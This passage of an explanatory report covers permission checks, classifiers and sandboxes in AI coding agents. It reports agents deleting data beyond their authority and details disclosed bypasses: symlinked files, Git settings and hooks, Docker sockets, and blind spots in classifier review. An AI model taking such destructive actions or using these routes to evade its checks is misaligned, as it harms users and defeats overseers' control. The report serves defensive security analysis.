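The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% that Rashidi cites comes from a smaller test of 76 scenarios, which the researchers ran with and without a statement of the agent's authority. They tested Claude Code with three models.

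| Model inside Claude Code | Overstepped with the statement | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Rashidi describes 17.1% as the upper end of the range, but the table contains a higher figure. The statement also had a much smaller effect in the full benchmark, where the scenarios varied in other ways too, at only 2.6 percentage points for Claude Code with GLM-4.6.

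The full benchmark gives a better idea of the range, from 0.2% to 27.7%. The agent program made more difference than the model:

| Agent program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands, an open-source agent, asks for permission before it continues, while the other three agents ran with few restrictions. OpenHands still completed about as many tasks as the others, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. A permission check can therefore prevent much overstepping, at least when someone answers the questions carefully.

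*SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark of the same behaviour, found that agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Its software steered each agent towards the scenarios most likely to make it overstep, so 19.51% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary work. Both benchmarks also build traps into their scenarios, and most real folders probably do not hold the only copy of a production password next to junk files.

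Newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of their rebuilt incidents, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models they tested first. That is progress, but the rate is still too high to trust such a model with data that has no backup.

### What would have limited the damage

Three ordinary precautions would have changed these accidents in different ways: backups, separate credentials for production systems, and changes that someone can reverse or must accept before they take effect.

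| Accident | Backups | Separate production credentials | Reversible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Lemkin recovered the data, so a clear restore procedure would mainly have saved time and alarm | The agent could not have deleted the live records | Lemkin could have rejected the deletion before it reached the live database |
| Home directory | A recent copy elsewhere would have saved most of the files | No effect, since the agent needed only the user's own account | The user could have discarded the deletion |
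| Cost Explorer | A saved configuration might have shortened the outage but not prevented it | A role without the right to delete the live environment would have stopped the reported deletion | A review of the planned change could have caught it; restoring the service afterwards would still have taken time |

Separate credentials would have helped most in the two company cases, and Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account that the agent cannot use. On a personal computer, the equivalent is to run the agent where it cannot access the rest of the home directory.

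Backups need the same separation. Docker describes an investor, Nick Davidov, whose desktop agent deleted 15 years of family photos in early 2026. He got them back because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. Qu and colleagues mention the company PocketOS, which kept its backup on the same storage volume as its production database. In 2026, a Cursor agent erased both.

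## Why have approval prompts and command lists failed?

Some permission checks in coding agents failed because they examined the wrong thing or ran too late. Others failed because users had stopped reading the approval prompts or had turned them off.

### Checking a name and using an object

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many of the flaws in coding agents to one fault. A check approves a name, such as a file path or the text of a command, and a later step turns that name into an object, such as a particular file or a program's actual behaviour. If the object differs from the one expected at the time of the check, the approval covers something nobody considered.

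File paths are the simplest case. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a program that opens the link gets the other file. Suppose a user forbids an agent to edit diary.txt, but the project contains a link called shopping.txt that points to it. A rule that compares names will allow the agent to edit shopping.txt, which will change diary.txt.

The agent program matches the text of a command, which doesn't always show what the command will do when it runs. A list might allow a program that sorts lines of text because it normally just prints the result, but one extra option makes it overwrite an existing file with the sorted lines. Checking options doesn't help with an interpreter, such as Python's, because it runs whatever code it receives. Permission to start it is therefore permission to do almost anything the user's account can do.

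Approvals can have the same fault. Suppose a developer sees that a set of changes only corrects a spelling mistake, and allows the agent to save it to the project's history. If the agent adds another change before using the approval, an agent program that recorded only "the user allowed this save" will accept both changes. Commey argues that an approval should apply only to the exact content the user reviewed, and only once.

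File-system specialists have known about this gap for decades. Coding agents make it more dangerous because an attacker's text can lead the agent itself to create the misleading link or choose the unexpected option. Commey finds the same gap in project settings that Git applies and in files that other programs later execute.

### GhostApproval: prompts that named the wrong file

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on July 8, 2026, reports the file path version of this fault in six coding agents. The researchers built a project in which what looked like an ordinary settings file was a link to a sensitive file outside the workspace. When the agent followed the project's instructions to update the settings, it edited the sensitive file instead. An attacker could use such an edit to gain lasting access to the developer's computer.

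| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An offer to undo the edit, after the agent had made it | Fixed on May 27, 2026 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Claude Code | A question that gave only the link's name | Rejected the report; later versions warn about links |
| Cursor | A proposed edit that gave only the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
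| Google Antigravity | A question that gave only the link's name | Fixed on May 22, 2026 |
| Augment | No question | Acknowledged the report, with no fix by July 8 |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the agent had made the edit | Acknowledged the report, with no fix by July 8 |

The approval prompts in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity did not show the file that the edit would change, so reading them carefully would not have protected users. In Amazon Q and Windsurf, the user's answer came too late to prevent anything.

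Approval prompts sometimes left out information that the agent already had. Wiz found that the model's reasoning text in Claude Code had identified the settings file as a link to something else, but the program still asked the user to approve an edit under the file's harmless-looking name.

Anthropic told Wiz that the attack was outside its threat model, the set of attacks that Claude Code is designed to withstand. The user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. Wiz has the better argument, since someone who approves an edit to a file in the project has not agreed to change a file elsewhere on the computer.

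The dates are also in dispute. Anthropic later said it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, so the original warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested. By version 2.1.173, Claude Code found a link's real target and warned the user before writing to a sensitive file.

That is the main fix Wiz recommends, along with waiting for the user's answer before writing anything. GhostApproval is a disclosed vulnerability, and Wiz reports no victims. Wiz sells software that detects this kind of attack, but three vendors treated the flaw as real and fixed it.

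### Settings that took effect before the user answered

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report from the security firm Check Point, describes how a project's own settings could take effect before the developer answered. Anyone who can change a project's files can change these settings, and other developers receive them with the code.

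The researchers began with hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. Users read in the trust prompt that Claude Code might execute files with their permission. After the researchers accepted it, a hook from the project ran without another prompt. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

They then found a way around the new warning, a flaw recorded as CVE-2025-59536. A project could use its settings to approve its own MCP servers in advance, and Claude Code started them while the trust question was still on the screen. According to Rashidi, versions before 1.0.111 had the flaw, and the US vulnerability database rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10.

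CVE-2026-21852 exposed the user's API key. A project could change where Claude Code sent its model requests, and each request included the key. Because Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the approval prompt, starting it in a malicious project could send the key to an attacker. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could also give access to a whole team's files stored with Anthropic. Anthropic fixed the flaw in December 2025, and Rashidi gives the repaired version as 2.0.65.

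In both CVEs, the trust prompt was accurate enough, but Claude Code acted on the project's settings before the user answered. Even a user who correctly declined to trust the project was too late to prevent this. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the fix for both, which was to wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's configuration.

### How often people approve without reading

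Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These high rates are weak evidence that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer reads every request it receives and approves about 99% of them.

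A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Attention also declined during the session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands when run on them. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed.

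The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make the classifier the default. In his comment on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts do not make people behave safely. He points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

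Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but the difference still suggests that people read a question more carefully when it comes rarely and they care about the answer.

### Lists of forbidden commands

Many agent programs refuse commands on a forbidden list, run those on an allowed list, and refer the rest to the user or a classifier. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested how well the forbidden lists work. It studied the 1,709 lists mentioned earlier, which came from projects that use Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent OpenCode.

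Their tool, ShellSieve, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the documentation of each command on a standard Linux system and proposes file operations the command could perform. The study covers seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing their permissions or owner.
2. ShellSieve runs each proposal in a sandbox and checks whether the operation happened. If it failed, the model gets up to five chances to correct the proposal.
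3. ShellSieve compares the confirmed results with each list. If a list blocks one command that deletes files, for example, the researchers assume that its author wanted to prevent deletion. They call the list fragile if it misses any other command that does the same.

By this definition, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the operation they were meant to block. One list named six programs that display text, to keep the agent from reading files that contain secrets. It omitted programs that copy or compare files, some of which can also display a file's contents.

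Chen and Lin found two likely causes. People who write the lists tend to overlook less common commands, and they seem to leave out versatile ones that the agent needs for legitimate work. Commands that could perform several of the operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. The evidence went against a third suspected cause, that some commands had hidden abilities, because a popular guide to everyday use listed the relevant ability for most of the missed commands.

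Completing a list would mean adding an average of 217 commands to block reading fully and 54 to block deletion. These figures apply to one standard system, and every program a developer installs could add more commands to block.

The percentages make the risk look greater than it is. A list counts as fragile if it misses a single command, even if it blocks the ones an agent is most likely to use. The agent program also normally asks the user before running a command that is missing from the list, so the gap matters most when the user approves without reading, has allowed the command in advance or has turned the prompts off. However, the true rates may be higher, because the model that proposed the bypasses probably missed some.

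Professional agent developers make the same kind of omission. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs powerful enough that the classifier must always review them. Chen and Lin found that the list left out a standard utility that can also start other programs. They reported this to Anthropic, which was still reviewing the report when they published.

### Lists of allowed commands

A list of allowed commands seems safer than a list of blocked ones because the agent program asks about anything the list's author forgot, but the program still has to work out what each command contains. One line of text can combine several commands or hide one inside another. The program that runs the line may also divide it differently from the program that checked it, so an approved line may run commands that the check didn't identify.

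In *Bad Vibes*, their slides for the security conference Black Hat Asia 2026, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman count 26 reports of such flaws in 16 products. Seven have CVE numbers, some of them not yet public.

| Product | Reports |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 |
| Kiro | 4 |
| Cursor | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 |
| Roo Code | 2 |
| Codex, Copilot in Visual Studio Code, GitHub Copilot CLI, Cline, OpenCode, Amp, Crush, CodeBuff, Kilo Code, Qodo and Zencoder | 1 each |

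The counts partly reflect how much time the researchers spent on each product, so they do not rank the products by safety. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman warn that an agent with few CVE numbers has probably not had fewer flaws. They add that most of the large vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVE numbers. The same slides count another 43 reports of flaws in how agents control access to files, many of which involved different names for the same file.

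The number of products affected suggests that it is very hard to predict what a command will do from its text.

### Why users switch the checks off

Users often have to choose between constant approval prompts and giving the agent unrestricted access. Rashidi notes that Zhong and colleagues found this choice throughout their review of file misuse. An agent that stops every few minutes cannot work unattended, so users look for ways to avoid the prompts.

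Anthropic's measurements show that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line program had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, which is nearly the same thing. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

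*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of the company's own Codex users had allowed every command that begins with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without restrictions.

These users had reasons, since most prompts concern harmless actions and interrupt work immediately, while an accident or attack may never happen. But a check that works only while users tolerate it will protect few of them for long. A sandbox can reduce the number of prompts because actions that stay inside it need no approval. Anthropic says its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

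### Classifiers that answer for the user

Vendors have responded with automatic reviewers, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions run without review, including searches, actions that match a user's narrower rules, and edits to files inside the project. A fast filter checks whether any other action might be dangerous. If it flags one, the classifier reasons about the same material before deciding.

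The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This makes it harder for an agent to argue for a bad action and keeps most injected text away from the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. Anthropic made this mode the default on most individual and team plans starting August 14, 2026.

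In OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex, a separate agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions using Auto-review stop for a person's approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode.

Published error rates vary widely with the test. The table's figures for ambiguous tasks come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of Claude Code conducted in April 2026. The other figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

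| Agent | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | No separate figure |
| Claude Code | Artificial attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% | No figure |
| Claude Code | Ambiguous tasks, counting only actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
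| Claude Code | Ambiguous tasks, counting all actions | 81.0% | No figure |
| Codex | Artificial cases of overstepping | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% | No separate figure |

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

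Anthropic could have chosen a stricter setting. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a long session would have many false alarms, which would bring back the interruptions the classifier was supposed to remove.

#### Where the classifiers are weakest

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests about running and maintaining software in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. The high miss rate comes partly from this deliberate ambiguity, and they stress that the rate does not contradict Anthropic's figure. The classifier also never reviewed edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. In clean-up tasks, 92.9% of the dangerous actions got through.

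Claude Code did much better in prompt injection tests. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. Even with the checks bypassed, attacks on the latest of those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models, and the test provides little evidence of what the classifier added. In the same test, Auto-review in Codex cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

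A classifier that looks for the user's intent can fail when the user unknowingly passes on an attacker's request. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included a request for stored cloud credentials among routine setup steps, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack, because the user appeared to want the action.

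OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "not a deterministic security guarantee". Anthropic described auto mode in similar terms after Rehberger's successful attack, according to his paraphrase, which The Next Web reports in *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

### The case for keeping the checks

Permission checks can take account of what the user wanted, which a sandbox cannot do. A sandbox that allows an agent to delete old branches of a project will allow it to delete all of them, while a user or classifier can notice that the request covered only one. Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the attempt because the role went far beyond the request.

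Classifiers also did better than manual approval in flagged sessions from real use. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is suggestive at best, because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, and a model did the grading.

Command lists are easy to set up, and a few lines can block the most familiar destructive commands, which are often the ones an agent runs by mistake. They protect less well against an agent that keeps looking for another way to finish its task. Anthropic says its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around a restriction.

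The checks also record what an agent proposed and who approved it, which helps people reconstruct an accident. Commey would have agents state the purpose of each request for the reviewer and the log. The decision to allow the request would never depend on that statement, because an attacker who controls the agent can write a convincing one.

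## Why can a working sandbox still leave the computer exposed?

A sandbox does not rely on users to read prompts or on software to predict a command's effects from its text. But it confines only the processes inside it, and a developer's computer runs many other programs that read the same project. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven flaws in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's code editor Antigravity. The three researchers work for Pillar Security, which also reported the Gemini CLI cloud flaw. In almost every case, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file that the rules permitted, which a program outside the sandbox then ran or relied on.

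### What the agent runs, what it writes and what trusts it

Cohen and colleagues describe a sandbox's boundary as having three layers:

- direct execution, meaning the commands the agent can run;
- workspace writes, meaning the files it can create or change;
- host trust, meaning what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files.

Vendors have mostly worked on restricting direct execution and workspace writes. Usually, an agent can change anything in the workspace but nothing outside it. That protects the host only if project files do nothing until a person opens them, but many take effect automatically. An editor may start the copy of Python it finds in a project, scan the project's Git settings, load its automated tasks and run its hooks. Developers accepted these features before coding agents existed because a colleague had usually written the settings. Now an agent may write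 them, and a stranger's bug report may influence what it writes.

Permission checks also miss the problem, because the agent program checks the file write, which looks like any other edit, and another program starts the command later. The weakness extends beyond Pillar's examples. Commey tried eight handoffs of this kind, and all of them got past a command list combined with a command sandbox.

### One escape, by roles

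A flaw in how Cursor handled hooks is one example of this pattern. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Cursor had a compatibility feature that accepted hooks from a project settings file designed for Claude Code.

1. The writer was the agent. The sandbox confined it to the workspace, where it could create any file, including this one.
2. The reader was Cursor's hook engine, which ran outside the sandbox with the user's authority. When the agent finished its turn, the engine ran whatever command the file named.
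3. The missing rule was a condition on the reader. Cursor did not require the user to approve a hook that came from a project file, and it did not run the hook inside the agent's sandbox.

If the agent itself had asked to run the same command, Cursor would have applied its sandbox and approval rules. Cohen suggests that the compatibility feature contributed to the problem, because designers focus on their own product's settings folder and treat another product's format as a background detail.

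Cohen's basic fix is a separate approval prompt that names both the command and the file it came from. The stronger fix is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, a malicious project could also include the file, so an attacker did not necessarily need the agent to write anything.

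### The seven findings

Cohen and colleagues sort their findings into four classes. The table leaves out how the Antigravity flaws work, because Google has not said that it fixed them.

| Class | Product | Assumption that failed | Repair or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile that allows by default | Antigravity | The rules listed every dangerous operation | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
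| Project settings that act as code | Antigravity | Settings in the workspace were only data | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor (hooks) | A hook in the project had the user's consent | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor (Python) | No program outside the sandbox would run files from the workspace | Fixed in 3.1.2 (CVE-2026-73217) |
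| Project settings that act as code | Cursor (Git) | Git always keeps its settings in the same place | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Command judged safe by name | Codex | A Git command for viewing changes could not write files | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Privileged local service | Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Confining the agent also confined the services it could call | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-73218); the other two did not treat it as a flaw to fix |

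Two of the CVE numbers are newer than Pillar's report. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) and *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) both give August 11 as the publication date.

Some accounts make the repairs sound more complete than they are. Pillar's summary marks the local-service finding as fixed, but it is fixed only in Cursor. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says three vendors have patched, but also reports that Google did not patch its two Antigravity findings. Four of the seven findings are fixed in every affected product.

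#### Profiles that allow by default

A sandbox profile is the set of rules that the operating system applies to a confined process. It can deny everything except what the agent needs, or allow everything except known dangers. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, found that Antigravity's Mac profile allowed everything by default. Anyone writing such a profile has to think of every dangerous feature in the operating system, just as a list of forbidden commands has to include every dangerous command. Lisichkin admits that the safer, deny-by-default profile is a nuisance to write, since a missing permission can make the agent hang for no obvious reason.

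#### Project settings that act as code

Many Python projects contain a virtual environment, a folder with the project's own copy of Python and its libraries. Cursor comes with an extension that looks for these folders and starts each copy of Python to learn its version. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, showed that the agent could replace the Python program with one of its own, which the extension would then start outside the sandbox.

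The extension recognises a virtual environment by the files in it, and Lisichkin got the same result in folders whose names had nothing to do with Python. Forbidding changes to folders with the usual names therefore would not have helped. The fix has to prevent changes to those files wherever they are, or stop the automatic search.

Cursor's protection of Git settings had a similar gap. These settings can name programs for Git to run, so Cursor's sandbox stopped the agent from changing the settings file in its usual location. Cohen (2026) points out in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that Git can keep its data elsewhere. The agent could create a repository with settings in a folder the rule did not cover, and Cursor's own Git extension would find the repository and run Git on it. Like many permission checks, the rule failed because it protected a name rather than the object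 the name referred to.

#### Commands judged safe by name

Codex ran certain commands without approval and outside the sandbox, on the assumption that they were harmless whatever options they were given. One was a Git command that normally displays a saved change. Fogel (2026) found in *GitPwned* that one of this command's options could write files, including Git's settings file. A later, routine Git command would run the attacker's program.

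In this case, the list exempted the command from the sandbox, so the agent never had to escape it. In Fogel's demonstration, Codex asked for approval when the agent tried to download something, so the controls worked for commands not on the list. OpenAI received the report on January 7, 2026, and released the fix on February 4.

Fogel also mentions an earlier escape from the Codex sandbox. Codex decided where the agent could write based on a working folder that the model chose, so the model could in effect set its own limits. An operating system will enforce such limits correctly, but they offer no protection against a misled model.

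#### Privileged local services

Giving an agent access to the container system Docker is risky because Docker's central service runs with administrator rights. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains that this service can give a container access to any folder on the host, so an agent that can send requests to the service can get around its own sandbox.

Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, tested Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, whose Mac sandbox profiles all blocked anything they did not explicitly allow. All three sandboxes kept the agent from writing outside the workspace, but through Docker it could read and change the user's whole home directory. The attack worked only on computers with Docker Desktop where the user had turned on network access for the agent, which is off by default in Cursor and Codex. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail*, the attack on Cursor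 also required another developer tool for containers.

### Git settings as a repeated way out

Git's ability to start other programs caused security problems before coding agents were involved. Sonar showed that terminal add-ons that display a project's Git status could run an attacker's command as soon as a developer entered an untrusted folder. The cause was a Git setting that names a helper program to report changed files, which is meant to make Git faster. Coding agents and their editors run Git automatically and often, in projects the user may never have inspected.

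In February 2026 Cursor disclosed CVE-2026-26268. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), a misled agent could write to poorly protected Git settings and hooks, and Git would run the attacker's commands outside the sandbox the next time it used them. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5, but did not fix the Git flaw that Cohen found, where the settings were in a different folder, until version 3.0.

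Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-8013* (2026) describes another route to the same result. An attacker can hide a complete Git repository, with its own hooks, among the ordinary files of a project. When the agent runs a routine Git command, the hooks run too. The attacker doesn't need prompt injection, having already written the dangerous files. According to the blog post *Cursor's AI Agent Executes Malicious Git Hooks. Nobody Clicked Anything* (2026), the security firm Novee published the details on April 28, more than two months after the CVE record appeared. GitHub's Copilot CLI had a similar flaw with nested repositories, which Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45033* lists as fixed in version 1.0.43.

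On September 1, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published a group of flaws called GitSpawn. Grith, a security vendor, describes them as eight ways to run an attacker's code in seven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code, Goose, Grok Build and Hermes. Four of the eight had no fix on the day of publication. In all eight, the Git settings that come with a project specify a program, and Git runs it. Blake (2026) attributes the flaws to routine Git checks that the agents make when they start, in *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. A better-trained model would make no difference, because the agent program runs these checks without involving the model.

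Grith tested possible repairs with one hostile setting:

| Configuration of Git | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard | The attacker's program ran |
| With a safety option that Git introduced in 2022 | The attacker's program ran |
| With the dangerous setting cleared for each Git command | Git did not run the program |

The 2022 option restricts nested repositories, so it does not apply to a project whose own main settings are hostile. Claude Code uses the third method, which works only for the settings that the developers remember to clear. Rapid7 counts more than 15 other settings that can specify a command.

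Rules about what an agent may write can't stop GitSpawn, because a stranger supplies the file before the agent starts. Such a rule would have stopped the attack in the hook example if the agent supplied the file. For GitSpawn, the protection has to apply to the program that reads the file.

### Disputes over severity

Google classed both Antigravity findings as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user directly or get the user to trust a repository that contained a prompt injection. Pillar responded, according to The Next Web, that developers open unfamiliar repositories all the time and that this is the everyday risk coding agents introduce.

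In Google's defence, the flaw in the sandbox profile works only if the user has turned off Antigravity's Secure Mode, which is on by default, and has let the agent run commands without asking. Lisichkin replies that people stop requiring approval when they tire of giving it, and that some turn on the sandbox so they can stop worrying. The measurements of Claude Code users suggest that such choices are common. Pillar describes the project-settings finding as a bypass of Secure Mode, so the defence that the mode is on by default does not cover it.

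Google's reasoning is weaker on prompt injection. A sandbox is meant to limit the damage when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Rating a hole in the sandbox as minor because an attacker must first mislead the model means relying on the model to resist, when the sandbox was supposed to be the backup if it didn't. The difficulty of the attack is a fair reason to fix other flaws first, but it doesn't show that the boundary works.

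The Codex report raised the same issue. The first reviewers, at the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, could not reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel argued that a model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing in Codex would then stop the command. OpenAI rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 and paid a bounty.

OpenAI agreed that Codex was not supposed to let an agent write outside the workspace, and it paid for the Docker report, but it classed the problem as informational and declined to request a CVE number. It justified this by saying that the current version of Codex blocks connections to services such as Docker unless the user's settings explicitly allow them. Lisichkin, however, describes turning on only general network access. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI changed the permissions after the test. If Codex now requires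 a specific exception for Docker, OpenAI has a reasonable case that a user who adds one has chosen to widen the boundary.

The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk. The product may therefore be behaving as designed, but a documented warning does not stop an agent from using Docker. Cursor rated nearly the same attack as high severity and changed its product.

Cursor was less consistent in handling another report. On February 19, 2026, the security firm Cato told Cursor about two sandbox flaws, which it named DuneSlide. According to Anti-Abuse, Cursor rejected the report four days later because its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers. Cato objected, and Cursor reopened the case. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) reports that Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0 on April 2 and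 that each scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity. One of them has the same CVE number that Wiz gives for GhostApproval in Cursor.

In July, Manifold reported that a project could run commands through Cursor's command-line agent before the user had decided whether to trust the project, and that these commands could run outside the sandbox even when the user had turned it on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor fixed the early execution within three days. Cursor then closed Manifold's report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact, and published no advisory, so users who relied on its advisories would not have known they had a reason to update.

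Severity scores do not settle these arguments, because they depend on the disputed assumptions. The Python and Docker flaws in Cursor each score 7.7, based on the assumption that an attack requires particular conditions on the victim's computer and some user action, even if only passive. CVE-2026-26268 also ends with an attacker's command running outside the sandbox, but Positive Technologies lists it at 9.9, assuming no user action. The blog post about Novee's disclosure gives the same flaw 8.1. The scores also come from different versions of the scale, and DuneSlide drops from 9.8 to 9.3 on the newer one.

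### Has anyone used these flaws?

No real attack is known to have used any of the seven Pillar findings. Anti-Abuse found no public evidence that anyone had exploited DuneSlide, and the official record for CVE-2026-26268 listed no exploitation when it appeared on February 13. These are therefore disclosed vulnerabilities, not incidents.

As with Plugin4Shell, the lack of known victims is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because an attack would leave only an ordinary-looking project file and a command started by a trusted program such as the editor. Cohen and colleagues say that such handoffs are invisible by default on a developer's computer. This is plausible, but it is also a sales argument for Pillar's software, which records what an agent wrote, which program read it and what ran afterward. The report on the seven findings advertises that software.

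Pillar's interest probably affects the emphasis more than the facts. Cursor and OpenAI confirmed several of the flaws by fixing them, and Commey's tests independently found the same weakness. But Pillar's conclusion that sandboxing an agent is "not enough" makes a monitoring product sound necessary, while the fixes in Cursor and Codex did not require customers to buy one. Publishing the seven flaws under a title about a week of escapes also makes them look like a sudden emergency, although Cursor had fixed three of its four flaws in version 3.0, released more than three months earlier.

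### Repairs

A profile that denies by default fixes the first class of flaw, because any feature the profile's author forgot stays blocked. It did not stop the Docker attack, which needed only a permitted connection to a powerful service. Access to each such service therefore needs its own decision. AI-Jail, an open-source sandbox for coding agents, allowed access to Docker by default until July 2026, when its developer turned it off by default and added an explicit warning for anyone who turns it on.

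Vendors can also protect project files that can cause code to run. The code editor Zed protects Git's data from commands that its agent runs in the terminal. In strict mode, Google's Antigravity 2.1.1 asks for confirmation before the agent accesses certain folders, including one for editor settings, according to a reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* Google released that version on June 22, a month before Pillar published, but the reply does not mention Pillar's findings. Version 1.0.9 of Antigravity's command-line tool added Git's folder to the locations it treats as dangerous, according to the release notes *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.0.9*.

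Protecting files by name will miss some cases, as the Python and Git flaws showed. Cohen's test is whether any program outside the sandbox will later execute the file. Agents sometimes have good reason to change such files, for instance to set up a new Python project, so a complete ban would block real work. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval for these changes. They also suggest recording whether the user, the original project or the agent created each file, so that an editor could block automation that an agent had just written.

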